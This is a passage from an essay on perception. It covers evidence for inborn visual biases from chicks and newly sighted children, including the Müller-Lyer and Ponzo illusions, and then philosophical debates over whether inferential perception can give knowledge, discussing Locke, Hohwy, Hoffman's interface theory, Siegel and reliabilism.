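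Hershberger's result is good evidence for an inherited bias, because these chickens had it even though everything they had seen favoured the opposite one. It doesn't show that a chicken represents the direction of light, and it may not apply to people, who have a much longer childhood. Touching shaded shapes can change the direction people assume light comes from. An inherited starting point that experience can change would explain both findings.

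Newly hatched chicks can also get shape from motion, an ability Ullman explained by an assumption that objects are rigid. Chicks imprint on an object they see soon after hatching, becoming attached to it and following it. *Mom's shadow* reports that chicks recognised familiar shapes in displays of random dots that look solid only when they move. These chicks had very little time to learn that objects are usually rigid.

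### Children who saw illusions at once

Older children who have just gained their sight can say which of two lines looks longer, which newborns cannot do. In *Immediate susceptibility to visual illusions after sight onset*, Gandhi, Kalia and colleagues (2015) tested such children in India on two illusions that many psychologists had explained by learning.

In the Ponzo illusion, two equal horizontal lines lie between a pair of converging lines, and the one nearer the point of convergence looks longer. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines have short fins at their ends, and the line whose fins spread outwards looks longer than the one whose fins fold back like arrowheads. Gregory explained the Müller-Lyer illusion by depth. Fins that spread outwards look like the far corner of a room, and fins that fold back look like the near corner of a building. If two lines have images of the same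 length on the retina, the one that seems farther away should look longer. On the usual version of this account, people learn what such corners look like by living among buildings.

The nine children were 8 to 16 years old and had been born with dense cataracts in both eyes. *Is visual perception WEIRD?* (Amir and Firestone, 2025) describes how surgeons replaced the lens in one eye, which was then patched for 48 hours. The experimenters tested each child shortly after taking off the patch. On every version of the Müller-Lyer figure, every child chose the line that usually looks longer. If the children had been guessing, the chance of all nine choosing that line on a given version would have been 1 in 512.

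The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleagues object that the sample was tiny and the measure crude, and that nobody knows how well the children had seen earlier in life. Amir and Firestone answer that nine children are enough when all nine give the same answer. Their agreement rules out guessing, but the children could have been comparing the whole figures rather than the lines. If a 10 cm line has 3 cm fins that spread outwards at 45 degrees, the whole figure is about 14 cm long, compared with 10 cm when the fins fold inwards. Amir and Firestone find it remarkable that newly sighted children see the illusion although they are bad at separating the parts of a scene. But a child who has trouble separating a line from its fins is especially likely to compare whole figures. Comparing whole figures wouldn't explain the Ponzo illusion as easily, because the lines being compared in it have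 no fins.

Sight before surgery is a more serious problem. In *Size constancy following long-term visual deprivation*, Andres, McKyton and colleagues (2017) tested 23 Ethiopian children who had cataract surgery years after birth. Most could judge an object's size reasonably well whatever its distance, but these children turned out to have had some vision before surgery, typically only at very close range. Andres and colleagues think this experience, rather than an innate ability, probably explains the result, and they question Gandhi's conclusion for the same reason. Amir and Firestone reply that detecting light, dark and movement close to the eyes could not teach a child about the corners of rooms. Their reply is plausible for the Müller-Lyer illusion, but less so for judging the size of nearby objects.

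Touch avoids the problem, because people who have never seen can also experience the Müller-Lyer illusion by running a finger over raised lines. In one experiment that Amir and Firestone describe, blindfolded sighted people judged the two lines equal only when the one with folded fins was about 30% longer, compared with 28% for vision. A corner of a room produces fins in a flat image, but a finger tracing the corner feels nothing like them. This counts against Gregory's explanation and makes it doubtful that the illusion depends on any assumption about depth. The children may have been born with a bias in judging length, like bathroom scales that read 2 kg too high, rather than with knowledge of perspective.

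Such a bias could still reflect the world. Amir and Firestone cite a study by Catherine Howe and Dale Purves, who scanned natural landscapes with a laser to measure the distance of every point. Image patterns that matched a line with outward fins were more likely to have physically long sources than patterns that matched a line with fins folded back. Adding scenes with buildings made no difference. Human ancestors therefore met this regularity long before there were buildings, and selection could have favoured a visual system that fits it. But the match doesn't prove that selection produced the illusion, and it would not explain why the illusion also occurs in touch.

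### What late sight changes

Some later results agree with Gandhi's. *Testing geometry and 3D perception in children following vision restoring cataract-removal surgery* reports that two children saw both illusions four to six days after surgery to remove cataracts from both eyes. *Low vision aids and age are associated with Müller-Lyer illusion* found that the illusion was stronger in children visually impaired from birth than in children with healthy sight, and that it weakened with age. If people acquired the illusion by looking at corners, it would more likely be weaker in the impaired children and strengthen with age. An older case is less clear. *Recovery from Early Blindness* describes S.B., a man who regained his sight in middle age. When he adjusted one line to match a 74 cm line, his errors ranged from 10 to 17 cm, compared with an average of 20 cm for ten people with normal sight.

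Sinha, Crucilla and colleagues (2020) found in *Mechanisms underlying simultaneous brightness contrast* that newly sighted children also see a grey patch as darker on a light background than on a dark one. Measurements of natural scenes explain why this tendency is useful, but the children had no time after their surgery to learn it from such scenes.

Other abilities are missing or weak at first. *The limits of shape recognition following late emergence from blindness* reports that newly sighted children in Ethiopia did much better with simple cues, such as contours of brightness or colour, than with shading. Vogelsang (2025) tested ten late-sighted children on Gestalt grouping and found no clear improvement a month after surgery. The five children tested again about four months after surgery still did poorly, although typical infants respond to some grouping cues by four months of age.

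These failures are weaker evidence for learning than they seem. *The size-weight illusion is unimpaired in individuals* notes that abnormal input early in life may permanently change the developing nervous system. A child who cannot use shading after years of blindness may never have learned to, or may have lost an inborn ability through lack of use. Success soon after surgery is easier to interpret, provided the child saw very little before the operation.

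An ability that is absent at first and appears later is better evidence for learning. When two objects weigh the same, the smaller one usually feels heavier. Piller, Senna and Ernst (2023), in *Visual experience shapes the Bouba-Kiki effect and the size-weight illusion*, found that this illusion was absent in children shortly after cataract surgery but emerged within months. Years of blindness had evidently not destroyed their capacity for it. The children probably learned to expect visibly larger things to be heavier, though this expectation does not work like an ordinary prior, which would make the smaller object feel lighter.

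Late-sighted children can also learn to put together a shape that they see only in parts. *Learning to perceive shape from temporal integration following late emergence from blindness* (2021) reports that they improved with practice at recognising shapes through a narrow slit, which showed only a small part at a time. They could often recognise new shapes under similar conditions, so they had learned a more general way of combining glimpses, not just the practised shapes.

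## If perception is inferential, can it give knowledge of the world?

Many philosophers have worried that a perceiver who must infer what is in front of them never really knows that it is there, even if natural selection and learning have given them good assumptions about light, distance and solid objects. An inference can go wrong, and the perceiver seems to have no way to check its conclusion except by perceiving again.

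### Three ways to be indirect

People who call perception indirect may be making any of three claims:

- The process that leads to a perception is an inference.
- People are aware of something inside themselves, such as an image or a sensation, that stands in for the object.
- A belief based on perception is justified only if the perceiver has an argument for trusting perception.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Perception* (2016) draws similar distinctions and adds that writers often call objects "directly present" without making clear which kind of directness they mean.

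If Ann looks at a gate 1 m wide and 10 m away, her visual system registers the 5.7-degree angle the gate subtends and how far her eyes turn inwards, and from these it literally infers the gate's width. She sees the gate but not the angle, and she could not say how large the angle is, so she is not aware of the angle as a stand-in for the gate. If asked why she believes there is a gate, she will say that she can see it. That may be enough to justify her belief, even though she could not defend her visual system's methods. Anyone who thinks she needs a better answer has to appeal to a principle about justification, because the facts about her visual system do not supply one.

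A guard who watches a gate on a monitor sees the gate indirectly, by seeing a picture of it. This is true even if he goes from the picture to the gate by habit rather than inference. It is a separate question whether he needs evidence that the camera works before he may believe what the screen shows.

### Locke's question

The English philosopher John Locke (1632–1704) thought that people perceive their own ideas and know other things only through them. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, he asked how a mind that perceives only its own ideas could know that they "agree with things themselves". People can check whether a portrait is a good likeness by comparing it with the sitter, but on Locke's theory they cannot check their ideas this way, because they cannot perceive things directly.

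Locke answered that the mind cannot invent simple ideas such as whiteness or bitterness, so they must come from things that act on it. But this shows only that the ideas have a cause. For example, a finger pressed against the eye causes an idea of light, but we cannot tell from the idea that a finger caused it.

Michaels and Carello quote the question to support an argument they credit to Shaw and his colleagues. Realists hold that the world exists whether or not anyone perceives it, and that perceivers know at least part of it. If perceivers are acquainted only with representations, nothing guarantees that a representation stands for a real object. Shaw and his colleagues therefore doubted that anyone could reasonably combine realism with the view that perception is indirect.

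This is a good argument against theories on which people are aware of inner stand-ins. It does not apply to Ann, whose visual system makes inferences but who sees the gate itself. The argument also does not depend on poor stimulation. Even if each pattern of light went with exactly one scene, a mind aware only of the light's effects would still have to find out which patterns went with which scenes.

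Direct perception doesn't answer Locke's question by itself either. Some philosophers hold that seeing a table and hallucinating one are different kinds of state, because only seeing has a real table as a part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this difference doesn't settle what each state entitles a person to believe. Someone could accept it and still hold that both states justify only the belief "I am either seeing or hallucinating a table".

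Michaels and Carello, like Shaw and his colleagues, count perception as accurate if it lets an animal act effectively. This standard is weaker than Locke's because it doesn't require comparing ideas with things. Perceivers can check whether they meet it, since a person who misjudges a gap between two posts bumps into one.

### Hohwy's sensory boundary

Hohwy thinks that perceivers infer the hidden causes of their sensations from behind a sensory boundary. The brain gets its information about the outside world only through the sense organs, so it can compare its hypotheses with sensory signals but never with the causes themselves. In *The Self-Evidencing Agent*, Hohwy (2026) builds on this idea to argue that to be an agent is to "self-evidence", that is, to actively seek sensory evidence for one's own model of oneself and the world.

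In *A metaphysics for predictive processing* (2025), Hohwy accepts that if perception is inferential, it is internal and gives perceivers only indirect access to the world. The philosopher Tobias Schlicht had argued that predictive theories are therefore committed to Immanuel Kant's transcendental idealism, on which people can know things as they appear but not as they are in themselves. In *More than roots* (2026), Laiho and Arstila also find that Kant and predictive theorists both emphasize mental representation over direct access to objects. Idealism would be awkward for a theory that explains perception by what brains do, since brains too would be known only as they appear.

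Hohwy's reply draws on Helmholtz's response to Kant. He defends structural realism, the view that people can know how things in the world are related even if they cannot know what those things are like in themselves. In Helmholtz's example of ripening berries, the redness and sweetness we perceive go together as the pigment and the sugar do, though they don't resemble them. Similarly, a perceiver who overestimated every distance by 25% would take objects at 8 m and 16 m to be at 10 m and 20 m. It would be wrong about both distances but would still know that one is twice the other.

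However, a structural realist who claims only that some relations in the world match those among our sensations claims very little, because one could arrange any large enough heap of pebbles to match them too. The matching relations must be the causal ones that actually produce the sensations, and the evidence for those comes through the same senses. Structural realism therefore gives predictive theorists a consistent alternative to idealism, which is what Schlicht's challenge called for, but it would not persuade someone who doubts that there is an outside world.

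The boundary also does not show that people are aware of stand-ins for objects. Everything Ann learns about the gate by sight comes through her retinas, but she doesn't see her retinas. The boundary would exist however rich the stimulation was, since even a pattern that fits only one scene has to enter through the sense organs. Ambiguity adds the need to choose between hypotheses, and the brain may choose the wrong one.

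### Does selection favour true perception?

The psychologist Donald Hoffman and his colleagues Manish Singh and Chetan Prakash doubt that perception captures even the structure of the world. They argue that natural selection favours useful perceptions over true ones, and they compare perception to the desktop of a computer. A blue icon lets the user delete or copy a file without knowing anything about circuits, but its colour is not a property of the file. On this interface theory, physical objects and even space and time may be only icons.

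Their case rests on simulations of evolution. Wilson (2021), in *Interface Theory vs Gibson*, describes one in which agents compete for a resource whose amount varies from 0 to 100. Amounts near 50 are the most beneficial, and too much is as bad as too little, as it can be with water. Each agent has only four possible perceptions, which we can think of as colours. A "realist" agent sees one colour for amounts from 0 to 25, another from 25 to 50, and so on, which keeps the amounts in order. An "interface" agent sees one colour for the most beneficial amounts, another for the next most beneficial, and so on, so it sees the same colour for amounts near 0 and near 100. Agents that gain more benefit leave more descendants. The interface agents routinely drove the realists to extinction, and realists had a chance only when a larger amount was always more beneficial.

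In a related simulation, Justin Mark let the perceptions themselves evolve. Robots searched a grid for drink cans, and each square held from 0 to 10 of them. Clearing a square earned 0, 1, 3, 6, 9, 10, 9, 6, 3, 1 or 0 points, in that order. Every robot saw each square as either red or green, and the first generation had random rules for which number of cans looked which colour. After 500 generations, the skilled robots all saw squares with 2 to 8 cans in one colour and the rest in the other. If all numbers of cans are equally common, it is easy to see why:

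| Rule for the two colours | Average points, first colour | Average points, second colour |
|---|---|---|
| Few (0–5) or many (6–10) | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Middling (2–8) or extreme (0, 1, 9, 10) | 6.6 | 0.5 |

A robot that can see only two colours does much better if they indicate reward, but those colours are not false. If green means 2 to 8 cans, a robot that sees green has completely reliable information about the square, though it can't tell 2 from 8. The robots also had only one use for cans. If the rules changed so that 2 cans brought the highest reward and 8 brought none, the evolved colours would be little help, while a robot that could tell few cans from many could adjust. Animals, by contrast, need to know about water for drinking, wading and not drowning, and their needs change during the day.

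The simulations give even less support to the claim that objects are only icons. They show which ways of grouping amounts increase fitness in a world where the programmer has included real differences in amount. The theory also relies on the fact that human perception evolved, which biologists learned by examining fossils and living animals. The mathematics of selection may hold whatever the world contains, but applying it to our ancestors depends on observations that the theory gives us reason to distrust.

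Hoffman and his colleagues conclude that evolution would never produce the accurate perceivers Gibson described. Wilson replies that they reach this result by assuming an inferential theory, in which perception starts from the quantities physicists measure and must work out what they mean for behaviour. Gibson's followers hold that affordances are real properties of the environment and that animals can detect them directly. An animal that perceived affordances would see something true that also tracked its payoff, so it should survive evolutionary competition. Wilson admits that Hoffman and his colleagues have not tested this prediction in their simulations.

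Wilson also discusses the dragonfly, which finds water to lay its eggs in by detecting the horizontally polarised light that water reflects. Shiny tombstones reflect such light too, and dragonflies lay eggs on them. Hoffman and his colleagues take the mistake as evidence that the dragonfly's perception is not veridical. Wilson thinks that the dragonfly correctly perceives a surface that polarises light, and that such surfaces support egg-laying in its natural surroundings.

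Michaels and Carello defended colour vision in much the same way. A surface's apparent colour does not simply follow the wavelengths of the light it sends to the eye, and critics took this mismatch as evidence that perception is inaccurate. According to experiments by Edwin Land, apparent colour follows a relation between how strongly surfaces reflect long, middle and short waves, and this relation stays the same when the lighting changes. Michaels and Carello saw no reason to treat this relation as less real than wavelength.

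Wilson is right that the result depends on what counts as a truth about the world. It is a fact that a square holds 5 cans, and it is just as much a fact that the square is worth 10 points to a robot. But the simulations do not assume inference, because each robot turns amounts into colours by a fixed rule. And a robot that detected the affordance would use the same colours as the interface robot, so the test Wilson suggests would not settle whether the colours show the robot a real property or hide one.

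This argument does not depend on poor stimulation. The number of cans determines the colour a robot sees, and the designer, not the stimulus, limited the robot to two colours.

### A fear that makes a face look angry

The philosopher Susanna Siegel is more concerned with whether perceptions can be reasonable than with whether they match the world. In an example from *(Ir)rational perception* (Siegel, 2017), Jill fears for no good reason that Jack is angry with her. When she sees him, her fear makes his face look angry, though anyone else would see a neutral expression. Siegel asks whether it is reasonable for Jill to believe what she sees.

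It seems reasonable for Jill to believe that Jack is angry because he looks angry to her, since she has no idea that her fear has affected what she sees. But then an unreasonable fear could become reasonable through the experience it produces. Suppose she starts with odds of 4 to 1 that Jack is angry, and that he would normally be five times as likely to look angry if he were angry as if he were not. If she treats the look as fresh evidence, her odds rise to 20 to 1. Yet if her fear would have made his face look angry whatever his mood, the look is no evidence either way, and her odds should stay at 4 to 1.

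Siegel concludes that Jill's experience gives her less reason for her belief than such an experience usually would. *The Rationality of Perception*, Siegel's reply to critics of her book of the same name, divides the argument into two steps. The first is that influences such as Jill's fear can weaken the support an experience provides. The second explains this weakening by inference. If Jill's mind has inferred the angry look from her fear, the experience inherits the fear's poor standing, just as a conclusion inherits the faults of its premises. The experience is then irrational, although Jill never deliberated about it.

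The arithmetic above suggests a simpler explanation, that the angry look is worthless as evidence because it doesn't depend on Jack. A drug that made every face look angry would have the same effect without any inference. Siegel acknowledges rival explanations of this kind. One is that Jill should be suspicious because she sees just what she feared. Siegel answers that people who expect to wake up in their own house usually do see it, and that if matching an expectation were enough to undermine an experience, people would hardly ever have reason to believe their eyes. She claims only to have shown how an experience could result from an inference, not that inference is the best explanation. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *The Rationality of Perception* questions how this possibility fits the facts about human minds.

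Jack Lyons devised a case that is harder for her. Someone believes for no good reason that the woods are full of snakes, and this belief makes them better at spotting real ones. If they used to notice five snakes in ten and now notice nine, without raising more false alarms than before, they seem justified in believing that there is a snake by the path. Their experience has an irrational source, as Jill's does, but it also depends on whether a snake is there.

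Adam Pautz objects from the opposite direction. He imagines a person who hallucinates a red sphere because of a prior outlook, and then, with no noticeable change, begins to see a real red sphere accurately. It seems odd that the person's reasons should suddenly improve. Siegel replies that such examples leave out too much. She considers police officers whose racial prejudice leads them to see a Black boy as dangerous, and argues that their belief is no more reasonable if the prejudice has shaped what they see as well as what they conclude. Her example gives a strong reason not to excuse the officers, but weaker evidence that the experience itself is irrational, because the fault could lie entirely in the prejudice.

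It is also uncertain how often such cases occur. In *Evaluating cognitive penetrability of perception across the senses*, Vetter, Badde and colleagues conclude that thoughts and knowledge can influence many of the senses but not all. In one experiment they describe, people smelled the same odour under the labels "parmesan cheese" and "vomit" and did not recognise it as the same. Sceptics reply that knowledge may change how people judge an experience without changing the experience itself. If Jill sees a neutral face but jumps to the conclusion that Jack is angry, she has made a bad judgement and there is no puzzle. Jill's case depends on the influence of emotions, which Vetter and colleagues do not review.

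Even if Siegel is right about Jill, her conclusion does not extend to everything Helmholtz called inference. An inference in her sense has to reflect well or badly on the person who makes it, and she says that many of the low-level processes psychologists call inferences would not qualify. Someone who sees a shaded disc as a bump is presumably neither reasonable nor unreasonable for doing so. Her argument also doesn't depend on poor stimulation, because the light from Jack's face is good enough for anyone else to see that he is calm.

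### Dependable without an argument

Reliabilists think it matters little whether perception is inferential. On the theory Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that is likely to produce true beliefs, whether or not the believer knows this about the process. Ann can know how wide the gate is if her visual system is usually right, whether it works out the width by inference, by association or by something like a planimeter. Reliabilists also reject the assumption behind Locke's question, that the mind must establish that its ideas agree with things before it can know anything about them. They think it is enough that the ideas do agree and that this is no accident.

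The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several objections, including Laurence BonJour's imagined case of Norman, who has reliable clairvoyant powers but no reason to think so. His powers make him believe that the president is in New York. Most people would not call this belief justified, even though a reliable process produced it. Lyons avoids this result by saying that reliability is enough to justify only beliefs that come directly from a perceptual system, and that other beliefs need reasons.

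The opposite problem arises if an evil demon gives someone experiences just like ours. The victim seems as justified as we are, even though almost all of the victim's beliefs are false. This is a serious difficulty for reliabilism as a theory of justification, but less so for reliabilism as a theory of knowledge, since nobody thinks the victim knows there is a gate when there isn't one.

A reliabilist also has trouble showing that perception is reliable. Suppose a driver tests a speedometer by taking the car's speed from its reading and then noting that the two match. Even a speedometer geared for the wrong wheels would always pass this test. Using sight to check sight has the same flaw. A driver who times the car between two kilometre posts does learn something, as does a person who touches a disc that looks like a bump, but each relies on another instrument or sense that could also be faulty.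 Reliabilism explains how perceivers can have knowledge if their senses are reliable, but it doesn't give them a way to prove that reliability to someone who refuses to trust any of the senses.

Poor stimulation affects how reliable perception is. Where posts stand on level ground, a walker who responds to the right ratio will judge the width of the gap correctly every time. Someone who always sees an ambiguous shaded disc as a bump might be right nine times in ten by day but only two times in ten beside a campfire. A reliabilist has to say which of these circumstances count towards whether the person knows that there is a bump. Ambiguity therefore makes some perceptual knowledge depend on an assumption that is true where the perceiver lives, though the perceiver does not need to be able to state or defend it.
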